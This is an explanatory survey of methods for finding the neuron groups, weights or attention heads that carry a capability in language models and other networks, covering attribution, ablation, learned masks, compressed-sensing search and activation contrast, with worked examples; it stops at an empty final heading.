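# Identifying the neuron groups behind a model capability: sub-network contrast and clustering methods

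## What it means for a group of neurons to carry a capability

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a computing unit that turns many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and nobody assigns their functions. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out which neurons do what. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say its goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, modifying the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and predicting which abilities a model will learn.

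Researchers often try to find the group of neurons behind a particular capability, such as adding numbers or naming state capitals. Some methods start with the capability and compare one part of the network with the rest, or compare the network's activity on two tasks. Others first cluster neurons that look or act alike, then test what each cluster does. Both approaches require researchers to define what it means for a group of neurons to carry a capability, and a single test does not settle that question.

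### One prediction, from Dallas to Austin

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question does not mention Texas, so the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons involved.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward layer. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to a running total called the residual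 stream, which the model converts into logits after the last layer.

Attention blocks consist of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. Without them nothing about Dallas could reach the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. The MLP blocks work on one position at a time, and they contain the neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The model multiplies the residual stream by the first vector, entry by entry, sums the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number. The model then scales the second vector by that number and adds it to the stream. (Many recent models, Llama included, multiply in a second such number as a gate, but there is still one activation per neuron.)

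A gradient measures how fast an output, such as the logit of "Austin", changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying the activation by the gradient gives an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron influenced this one prediction. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, the score is 0.6, meaning the logit would fall by an estimated 0.6 if the activation went to zero. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all neurons. However, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients only describe the effect of small changes around the current activation and can misjudge a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model.

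Arora and colleagues used a refined attribution score on the Dallas question and kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then hand-picked 23 of these that had informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups labelled Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

### Capabilities, sub-networks and masks

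*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) defines a capability roughly as a fine-grained specification of the behaviours expected of a model. It measures a capability by a failure rate, because a trained model makes occasional mistakes even at what it does well. In this sense, a capability is a class of inputs on which the model reliably does something, as measured by a stated test, so one right answer is not enough to establish it. For the Dallas case, the class might be the 50 questions about state capitals that Arora and colleagues wrote.

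Researchers need to state which test they used, because different tests can give different results. Accuracy measures how often the model ranks the right token first. Logit difference is the right token's logit minus a wrong token's logit. Damage to the model can halve the logit difference and leave accuracy at 100 percent, as long as the right token still ranks first.

A sub-network is any chosen subset of the model's neurons, heads or weights, and its complement is everything else. A mask records the choice as a list, with a 1 for each part kept and a 0 for each part left out. Researchers can set a mask by hand or learn it. For example, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, attach an adjustable number to each weight and train these numbers towards 0 or 1, with a penalty for keeping many weights.

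Testing every mask is infeasible. Four neurons allow 16 masks, and each additional neuron doubles the number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models that are small by current standards, with four billion parameters or fewer, and even the smallest has 229,376 MLP neurons. Every method is therefore a way of guessing which few groups are worth testing.

### Switching neurons off

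The test is ablation, which means replacing the activations of part of the model, running the model again and seeing what changes. Later layers still need a number from each ablated neuron, so the experimenter has to supply one. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input drawn at random, and counterfactual ablation uses its activation on an input matched to the original, such as the same question with Miami in place of Dallas.

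The choice of replacement activation affects the result, partly because different replacements test different things. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the model is about to name a capital. Replacing its activation on the Dallas question with its activation on the Miami question changes almost nothing, since the neuron is just as active on both. Setting it to zero may stop the model from naming capitals. Both results are valid, because the swap measures what separates Dallas from Miami, while zero ablation measures what the model needs to answer at all. Replacing the activation with its mean over capital questions has much the same effect as the swap.

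Ablation has a second problem, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". Besides deleting information, as intended, the substituted value can give later layers a signal that resembles some other input or clashes with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. The resulting damage doesn't measure what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0 percent of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resample ablation and 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation. Li and Janson argue that the excess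 damage under the other methods comes entirely from spoofing, because the optimal constant reveals no more about the input than a zero does.

Li and Subramani's results are more reassuring. When they repeated their experiments with zero and mean ablation, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 for groups of heads and MLP blocks and at 0.80 to 0.86 for groups of neurons. The two findings are compatible because Li and Janson ablated single components and measured fine changes in the predictions, whereas Li and Subramani ablated whole groups and counted correct answers. The ablation method probably matters less when removing a group is enough to make the answer wrong. The choice of method is most suspect when the effects being measured are small and come from single neurons.

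### Necessity and sufficiency

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses v(S) for the model's score when only the neurons in the set S are active and the rest are ablated, without retraining. Then v(all) is the intact model's score, and v(none) is the score with every neuron ablated, which can be above zero because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

The necessity of a group S is the drop its removal causes:

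v(all) − v(all without S)

Its sufficiency is how close v(S) comes to v(all). Arora and colleagues put this on a scale by computing

[v(S) − v(none)] / [v(all) − v(none)]

which is 1 when the group alone restores the full score and 0 when it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

The two tests can give conflicting results. For example, a model might have four neurons and two separate routes to the answer. Neurons A and C each respond to Dallas with a signal for Texas. Neuron B turns A's signal into "Austin", and neuron D does the same with C's. The invented scores below are percentages of capital questions answered correctly, with v(all) = 96 and v(none) = 4.

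| Group S | v(S) | v(all without S) | Drop | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 92 | 90 | 6 | no | yes |
| A, C | 6 | 5 | 91 | yes | no |
| A | 4 | 91 | 5 | no | no |
| C | 4 | 92 | 4 | no | no |
| A, B, C | 94 | 4 | 92 | yes | yes |

A and B form a complete route, so they are sufficient, but removing them has little effect because C and D still deliver the answer. A and C are necessary but not sufficient, because nothing signals Texas without them, but they can't turn Texas into Austin on their own. Chang and Bergen state the general rule that a circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it is the only one that performs one step of a behaviour, and sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates the behaviour. The rows for A alone and C alone also show that a researcher who removed only one neuron at a time would see little effect.

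Researchers also want the group to be small, because a group that is too large can still pass both tests. The whole network passes trivially, and A, B and C pass together even though C adds only two points to what A and B achieve alone.

Whether a set of neurons is sufficient for a capability also depends on what the experimenter leaves running. Arora and colleagues test a set of MLP neurons by ablating the other MLP neurons and leaving the attention heads running, so the set is sufficient when attention is working. Chang and Bergen's test is much harder to pass because they set all weights outside their sub-network to zero, except those that convert tokens to vectors and back and those that rescale the residual stream.

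A test of necessity can mislead because removing any large group of neurons is likely to hurt the model. The usual remedy is a control that applies the same ablation to randomly chosen groups of equal size and similar placement in the network. Li and Subramani subtract the control's damage from the group's before they call a group necessary. Even with this control, a group may look necessary for one capability because it matters to everything the model does. Chang and Bergen isolated a sub-network that predicts the next token from the current token alone. In one model it comprised 0.17 percent of the weights they considered, and removing it made the model produce incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Such a sub-network would look necessary for state capitals and for any other capability tested.

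### Starting from the capability or from the neurons

In sub-network contrast, the researcher first picks a capability and writes a test for it, then looks for a group of neurons that does well on its own while the rest of the network does badly without it. Related methods compare neuron activity on questions about capitals with activity on other questions. In clustering, the researcher groups neurons by a measure of similarity, then names the groups. Sharkey and colleagues make much the same distinction across interpretability as a whole, between finding components for given roles and finding the roles of given components.

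Contrast can find only what researchers think to look for, and its results depend on the test questions. If all the questions concern Texas, neurons for Texas will be mistaken for neurons for capitals. Clustering can find groups that nobody would have thought to name. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where the count wraps round, using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only in retrospect. The drawback of clustering is that researchers label a group after finding it, and a plausible label is easy to find.

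The Dallas neurons illustrate the danger. Arora and colleagues used attribution to find the neurons behind the answer to a specific question, then grouped them by hand. They tested the six groups by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group, whose six neurons had apt descriptions, did not change the top answer.

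### Neurons with more than one function

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they serve several functions, although we have so far described each neuron as having only one. Even the 23 hand-picked neurons do not all fit their groups neatly. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. This makes it hard to divide neurons into groups. If one neuron helps with both addition and state capitals, ablating the "addition group" also damages geography, and a clustering method that assigns each neuron to a single group misses one of its functions. Any partition of such a network into separate groups is therefore partly an artefact of the method.

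Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Many have given up on neurons as units and instead train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activations in a larger set of units meant to have one meaning each. Arora and colleagues argue that this move was premature. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with single neurons during training, and on a subject–verb agreement task about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly. Sparse autoencoders also reproduce the original activations imperfectly. Li and Subramani's results lend some support to this view, since groups of autoencoder units were about as specific to their tasks as groups of neurons in the one model where they tried autoencoders.

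But they also found that neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of the neurons selected for a typical example. The model may use largely different neurons to produce "Austin" and "Sacramento". It seems safest to treat membership in a neuron group as a matter of degree, with members that vary between inputs and also belong to other groups.

### Two senses of emergence

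Writers on neural networks use "emergent behaviour" for two different things. One is a joint effect, the difference between a group's effect and the sum of its members' separate effects. In the table, removing A lowers the score by 5 points and removing C lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 91, so the joint effect is 82 points. The other is an abrupt gain, in which a capability is nearly absent and then appears quickly as training goes on or as models get larger. A joint effect is a property of one finished network, whereas an abrupt gain is a change across a series of networks. Even when a capability grew slowly, its neurons can depend completely on each other.

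## Comparing a sub-network with the rest of the model

A researcher who starts from a capability can't find its sub-network by trying every possible mask, because there are far too many. A common solution is to train the mask by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train neural networks. This finds small sub-networks that perform well, but a sub-network selected for its performance on a task may do the task in a way the intact model never does.

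### Learning a mask

The researcher freezes the trained model's weights and trains a mask with one number per weight. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, masked weights because they think of a neuron as a wire that two computations can share while using different weights. To mask whole neurons, a researcher switches all the weights of each neuron on or off together.

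Ideally, the training would find the list of zeros and ones that minimises

error of the masked model on the task + λ × number of weights kept

where λ is the price of keeping a weight. Gradient descent moves in small steps, however, and there is no small step from 0 to 1. Researchers therefore relax the mask so that it can take values in between. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, compute each entry as

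m = σ(β × s), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where s is the number being trained and β controls how sharply the entry switches between 0 and 1. For example, take two weights with s = 0.1 and s = −0.05. When β is 1, their mask entries are 0.52 and 0.49, so both weights are about half on and training can still push either one up or down. Lepori and colleagues raise β to 200 over the course of training, at which point the same two values give entries very close to 1 and 0. The last step is a threshold, which keeps every weight with s above zero and drops the others.

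Csordás and colleagues instead give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9, and on each pass they randomly draw a 0 or a 1 for it using that probability. They then compute gradients as if the draw had been a continuous number. A penalty lowers the probabilities of weights that the task doesn't need, and at the end they keep the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. They use only zeros and ones in the forward pass because fractional values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

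The size penalty is largely what keeps the sub-network small. When Chang and Bergen trained masks without one, most of the resulting sub-networks contained roughly half of the model's weights, because nothing pushed the mask entries for irrelevant weights toward zero or one. They stopped training when the number of undecided entries, those between 0.1 and 0.9, fell below 1 percent of the number above 0.9. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones then changed the sub-network very little.

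### The double test

A sub-network is expected to do well on the task its mask was trained for, so researchers learn more by also running the complement (the rest of the model) and testing both parts on a second task. If the sub-network carries the capability, it should perform the target task and fail the second, and the complement should do the reverse.

Csordás and colleagues ran this test on networks that add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own inputs and output. They trained one mask on a + b, then inverted it to get the complement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a feedforward network, which processes its input in one pass, and for an LSTM, which processes it over several time steps. Guessing would get 1 percent right.

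| Part left running | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-network trained for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Complement | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

Both networks come close to a perfect result, which is odd because a + b and c + d are the same operation. The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two computations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the computations are. A researcher looking for "the addition neurons" of such a network would find only one of the two copies, and which one would depend on the test questions.

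In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply depending on an instruction, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. When they tested each sub-network on the other operation, the feedforward network tended to perform the operation its mask was trained for, regardless of the instruction. The LSTM tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. The researchers also found that some weights in image classifiers were needed mainly for one class.

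Csordás and colleagues point out that inverting the mask works only when the two tasks use entirely separate weights. If both tasks need a weight, it goes into the sub-network, and the complement fails at both. A bad result on the second task may therefore mean either that the tasks share a few weights or that the whole network is entangled.

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network that has learned one task has separate parts for the steps of that task. In one of their tasks, the network saw four images, each containing two shapes. In three images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the image that broke this rule. It could do this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching each image to a template of the whole arrangement. Other tasks involved the number of shapes, or grammar, such as whether a sentence contained both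 a singular subject and a singular verb.

They trained 30 networks on these tasks, and 29 reached over 99 percent accuracy. They then trained a mask to isolate a sub-network for one step, such as "inside", and ran the sub-network and its complement on two sets of examples, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and one where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the sub-network should do better on the first set and the complement on the second.

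As predicted, in all 16 combinations of network type, task and step, the sub-networks did significantly better on the step they were trained for. The complements gave weaker evidence, with a significant difference in only 8 of the 16 at the 5 percent level. In the task combining number and touching, for example, one type of image network seemed to check "touching" with a small separable part, while the part that counted shapes was much more diffuse.

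Two choices in the experiment favoured a positive result. Lepori and colleagues tried 24 training settings for each mask and, among those that reached 90 percent accuracy on the target step, kept the one whose complement showed the largest gap in the predicted direction. They measured this gap on separate validation examples, but they were still selecting for the effect they hoped to find. They also left out dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, because it makes a network more robust to losing a sub-network. The results show that networks can develop separable parts without any encouragement, but are a poor guide to how often this happens.

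### Training the mask to damage the complement

These experiments did not use the complement to train the mask. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) did, in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, by training the mask on how the model behaves with the sub-network removed. They searched four sizes of GPT-2 for the weights behind collections of 11 to 40 facts, such as "a cafe is a restaurant".

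Their loss adds up four terms:

- a suppression term, which is lowest when the complement spreads its probability evenly over every token in the vocabulary on the target facts;
- a term that keeps the complement's predictions on other facts close to those of the original model;
- a similar term for ordinary text;
- a penalty on the size of the sub-network.

Without the two middle terms, the easiest way to suppress the target facts would be to damage the whole model. The resulting sub-networks contained about 1.4 percent of the weights on average. Removing these sub-networks raised the model's perplexity on the target facts by an average of 253 to 5,589 percent, depending on the size of GPT-2. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct tokens.

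The study also compared masks over weights with masks over neurons, and both with random masks of the same size, using GPT-2 small and facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives the original model's perplexity, followed by the change after each removal.

| What is removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned set of weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
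| Learned set of neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The learned set of weights damages the target facts and almost nothing else. The learned neurons suppress the target facts even more strongly, but they harm other facts more than randomly chosen neurons do. We'd expect this if neurons are polysemantic. The result suggests that a handful of facts is easier to isolate in a set of individual weights than in a group of whole neurons.

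The method tests necessity and selectivity but not sufficiency, because no term in the loss requires the removed weights to produce the facts on their own.

Chang and Bergen's definition of necessity raises the question of what a model should do without a certain piece of knowledge. They write that if the whole model performs behaviour f0 and the sub-network performs f1, the complement should ideally perform f0 − f1, provided there is a clear way to subtract one behaviour from the other. Often there is no clear way to do this. Bayazit and colleagues decided that the complement should consider every token equally likely. But someone who had never heard of cafes would still complete "a cafe is a" with a noun, and probably not with "seventeen" or "of". The suppression term therefore requires the complement to lose more than the fact, so some weights may be in the sub-network because they help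 the model guess sensibly rather than because they hold the fact.

### A sub-network for predicting the next word from the current one

Chang and Bergen's own sub-networks avoid part of this difficulty because their target behaviour, bigram prediction, is defined for every input. A bigram prediction uses only the current token to predict the next one, so after "San" it might be "Francisco". Counting pairs of tokens in a large body of text gives the correct probabilities. Chang and Bergen trained masks to reproduce these probabilities in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models.

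They scored each sub-network by correlating its surprisal at each token with the surprisal calculated from the true bigram probabilities. In all the models they tried, the best sub-network reached a correlation above 0.95, while the intact models scored between 0.58 and 0.74. Performance levelled off at about 10 million weights whatever the size of the model, though much smaller sub-networks did nearly as well. The sub-network they analysed in Pythia 1B has about 1.4 million of the 805 million weights and reaches a correlation of 0.959. Most of its weights are in the first MLP layer.

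Removing this sub-network wrecks the model's output, while removing a random set of weights with the same size and the same distribution over the model's parts has almost no effect. This shows that the model needs these weights, and the sub-network's performance on its own shows that they can make bigram predictions. Concluding that they do this in the intact model takes a further step. Nobody knows how a language model should behave without bigram prediction, because its more sophisticated predictions may build on the simple ones. Chang and Bergen explicitly decline to claim that language models make bigram predictions in their early layers.

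### Whether the mask finds a solution or builds one

This gap affects every method that trains a mask. Even when the weights are frozen, deleting some of them changes what the network computes. With 805 million weights to keep or drop, an optimiser can choose among so many sub-networks that it may find a solution the full model never uses.

For example, suppose three neurons affect the score of "Austin" when the prompt mentions Dallas, and the model answers correctly if their contributions add up to more than zero. Neuron P contributes +3, neuron Q contributes −3 and neuron R contributes +2. In the intact model, P and Q cancel out, so R's contribution produces the correct answer. A mask trained on this question might keep only P, which has the largest positive contribution. P alone gets the answer right, with a score of 3, while its complement, Q and R, gets it wrong, with a score of −1.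 P therefore passes the double test for this question, even though it only offsets Q in the intact model.

Several controls bear on this objection. The most common compares the optimised mask with a few random ones, and the sub-networks of Bayazit and colleagues and of Chang and Bergen pass this test easily. But the test barely addresses the objection, because the optimiser selects its mask from an enormous number of candidates, and that mask would beat a few random ones even if the optimiser had built something new.

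A better control trains the same kind of mask on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so anything its sub-network can do must come from training the mask. When Lepori and colleagues ran this control, three of their patterns of results did not differ significantly from those of random networks, including the one for counting shapes in the task that combined number and touching. The other patterns did differ, so the control supports those findings but not the first three.

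Chang and Bergen's version of the control gave a more worrying result. In a Pythia 1B with all its weights random, mask training found a sub-network whose correlation with bigram predictions was 0.896. Restoring only the trained token embeddings (the weights that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to predictions) raised the correlation to 0.986, against 0.987 in the fully trained model. The trained embeddings alone reached only 0.628, so the mask closed most of the gap using random weights. Mask training had no size penalty here, so the comparison shows how well a mask can imitate bigram predictions, not how few weights it needs. Still, the existence of an accurate bigram sub-network is almost no evidence about what the model learned in its middle layers.

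Chang and Bergen acknowledge that mask training might be "too strong a probe", so they rely on other evidence, including the damage from removing the sub-network. They also trained a second set of masks to imitate the whole model with as few weights as possible, using an objective that did not involve bigrams. In Pythia 1B, one of these masks kept only 0.93 percent of the weights but contained 38 percent of the bigram sub-network, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance for masks with the same number of weights in each part of the model. This overlap makes it less likely that the bigram sub-network is an arbitrary product of mask training. But sparse masks of the second kind also end up making nearly bigram predictions, so the two objectives are not very different in practice.

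A sub-network that passes the random-network control may still not be one the model uses. Trained weights contain far more useful pieces than random ones, and a mask may combine them into a new solution that it could not have made from random weights. The remaining check is the complement test, which removes the sub-network from the intact model. If the capability is unharmed, the mask has found an alternative that the model does not depend on. If the capability disappears, the model depends on those weights, but they may only be offsetting others, as P does.

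It helps to measure the damage with a test that wasn't used to train the mask. Bayazit and colleagues removed a sub-network, fine-tuned the remaining model on common-sense questions, and found that it still struggled with questions that required the missing knowledge. If the mask had only disrupted how the remaining parts worked together, a little retraining might have restored performance.

### Recovering a few attention heads from many ablations

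Another response is to restrict the search. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for attention heads instead of weights and trains no part of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so there are far fewer options than in a mask over weights. The method also selects heads by how removing them affects the otherwise intact model, so a sub-network's ability to solve the task on its own is never a criterion.

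The simple approach is to ablate the heads one at a time, remove the one whose ablation does the most damage, and repeat. Finding five heads this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead ablate random combinations of many heads, then work out which heads were responsible for the damage.

For example, suppose a model has four heads and scores 80 percent on a maths test. Without heads 1 and 3 it scores 50, without 2 and 3 it scores 79, without 1 and 4 it scores 51, and without 2 and 4 it scores 80. Both bad scores came from runs without head 1, so head 1 is the important one, even though nobody ablated it alone. With a thousand heads the same reasoning requires a regression:

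accuracy in a run = baseline + sum of the effects of the heads ablated in that run + noise

Bair and colleagues estimate the effects with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the effects and therefore sets most of them to zero. They look for the heads with the most negative effects. According to the theory of compressed sensing, which covers recovering a few large values from a small number of combined measurements, the number of runs should need to grow only as k log(N/k) for k important heads among N. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27 times a constant. In practice they used between 100 and 400 runs, and got more stable results when they ablated every head about equally often.

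Bair and colleagues tested four capabilities in three Llama and three Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They set the outputs of the top five heads to zero. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost, averaged over three repetitions of the search.

| Capability | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 22.8 (Llama 1B) | 60.5 (Qwen 7B) |
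| Writing code | 6.9 (Llama 1B) | 49.0 (Qwen 3B) |
| Swearing | 21.8 (Qwen 3B) | 80.0 (Llama 8B) |
| Rhyming | 17.4 (Qwen 3B) | 32.7 (Llama 1B) |

Average accuracy on four tests of general ability never fell by more than 3.7 points. The effects also carried over to a different test of the same capability. Removing the heads found with school maths problems lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on bare arithmetic by 60.2 points. Bair and colleagues also report stronger localization in larger models.

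However, the selectivity is partly a result of the procedure, because the search also found what Bair and colleagues call universal heads, and they filtered these out before measuring the effects. Removing one such head from Llama 8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points in maths, 63.4 in code and 37.9 in general ability, and the model often repeated a single sentence. The filter is reasonable for finding heads specific to a capability, but it means we cannot tell from the results how much of a capability depends on specific heads and how much on general ones.

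The five heads are necessary for the capability but not sufficient, so they pass only half of the double test. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others, and the models performed poorly.

It is also uncertain exactly which heads belong to the group. Bair and colleagues compared their top five maths heads in Llama 8B with the top five from ablating each head once. On average, a third of the heads matched with 100 runs and just over half with 300. This matters less because two heads account for most of the effect, and removing just those two lowered accuracy by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same two heads in a 2024 study of arithmetic, using a different method. One head attended mostly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that these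 two heads are part of the model's own solution, though the other three may well be noise.

The regression assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, and it treats any joint effect as noise. ProxySPEX, a related method that models joint effects, performed about the same in a maths test, lowering accuracy by 41.9 points compared with 41.1 for the regression. The comparison is loose because limited computing power restricted ProxySPEX to searching three layers. The regression still has an advantage over removing heads one at a time when two heads can stand in for each other, because some of its random combinations leave out both.

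### Splitting the complement

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, also search by ablating many parts at once, but they choose each ablation based on earlier results. They study networks other than language models, mainly a simulation of part of a fruit fly's nervous system. The simulation is wired from a map of real neurons and produces a walking rhythm when one particular neuron receives a pulse. Their findings about the simulation may not hold for flies or for trained networks, but the search algorithm would work on any network whose neurons can be switched off.

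The simulation has 4,604 neurons. The search always keeps the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons that show the rhythm, which leaves 4,459 candidates for removal. Earlier researchers had published a reduced circuit of 148 neurons, made up of those 145 and three others, so there was already a known answer for the search to find.

The algorithm, called adaptive complement splitting, first tries removing all the candidate neurons at once. If the rhythm persists, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it splits the candidates into smaller parts and tries removing each part separately. If the rhythm persists without a part, the algorithm can remove all the neurons in that part after a single test. If not, it splits the part again, and continues until it has isolated the neurons it can't remove. When there are only a few of these, it removes almost all the others in large batches.

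It may be possible to remove either of two parts but not both, for instance because each contains a backup for the other. The algorithm therefore tests the successful removals again together, and if that fails, it applies them one at a time. Because of such cases, it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the search from seven random starting points (seeds). Five runs reached the published size of 148 neurons in 66 to 97 tests, and three of these recovered exactly the published set. The other two runs stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons, which shows that a single run of this algorithm can be far off. Both stopped well before their limit of 400 tests, so more computing time would not have helped them.

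Two of the 148 runs found a different set, in which another neuron replaced one of the three published ones. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this alternative under stricter conditions, on 32 new versions of the simulation with slightly different settings. It lost 0.078 on a rhythm score that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for the published set. Only the published set qualifies if the allowed loss is 0.05, but both qualify if it is 0.10, so whether the circuit is unique depends on how much loss the researcher allows.

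Their controls for the published set are unusually thorough. They removed each of the three neurons separately, replaced all three with random neurons, and replaced each one with its counterpart of the same type on the other side of the body. After each change, the rhythm failed in all 32 versions. Random sets of 221 neurons kept the rhythm when they included the three and lost it otherwise. At least in this simulation, the rhythm depends on exactly which neurons remain.

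In a second simulation, of 2,488 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues used a different search method, which removes groups of neurons of various sizes. It found 276 neurons whose removal reduced the match with the original motor response by 0.490, but removing 276 neurons at random reduced it by 0.502 on average. The search returned a definite list of neurons to keep, and only the comparison with random removal showed that they were no more important to the response than a random set.

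## Comparing neuron activity between tasks

Researchers can look for the neurons behind a capability by comparing neuron activity in the unmodified model on two sets of inputs, one that requires the capability and one that doesn't. This takes less computing power than training a mask or running hundreds of ablations. They score every neuron, select those with the most extreme scores, and then ablate or amplify that group to see whether the capability changes.

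Researchers using these methods have reported skill neurons, safety neurons, capability neurons, hallucination neurons and a "language network". Such groups often predict the behaviour they are named after, and ablating them often does some damage. There is much less evidence that they are specific to that behaviour.

### Two ways to score a neuron

The simplest score is the activation difference:

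average activation on inputs that need the capability − average activation on control inputs

A neuron that averages 3.0 on sums and 0.5 on sentences about animals scores 2.5, the difference between the two averages. The ranking depends heavily on the control inputs. If the sums contain digits and the animal sentences don't, neurons that only respond to digits will rank near the top, so sentences with dates and prices would be a better control. A raw difference also favours neurons whose activations are large on all inputs. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference by how much the neuron's activation varies between inputs, as a significance test does.

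Neither version shows whether the model uses the neuron's activity, since a neuron can respond strongly to sums without affecting the answer. Attribution scores address this by including the gradient, but activation times gradient fails when a neuron's effect has levelled off. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.9. At an activation of 2, the gradient and the score are both zero, even though switching the neuron off would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

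Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient over all activations between zero and the actual one:

IG = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is x, and P′ is the gradient of P. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

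IG ≈ (a / m) × [P′(a/m) + P′(2a/m) + … + P′(a)]

For a single neuron, the exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is what zero ablation of that neuron measures. The score therefore shares the weaknesses of zero ablation, including spoofing. Computing it one neuron at a time is also slower than ablating each neuron. The method saves time only when researchers scale down many neurons in a layer together, because each backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. The scores then add up to the effect of switching off all those neurons together, but a single neuron's score no longer equals the effect of ablating it alone.

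### Skill neurons and safety neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies that shaped how researchers compare neuron activity between tasks. In one, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced skill neurons. After prompt tuning, a light form of training that adapts a model to a task, the activations of these neurons predict the task's correct labels. Similar tasks shared more skill neurons than dissimilar ones.

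In 2024, Chen and colleagues identified safety neurons by comparing activations while models generated text. Intervening on about 5 percent of the neurons restored 90 percent of the safety behaviour. The safety neurons overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness, but the two behaviours activated the shared neurons differently. When capabilities share neurons in this way, a list of neurons doesn't fully distinguish them.

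### Capability neurons

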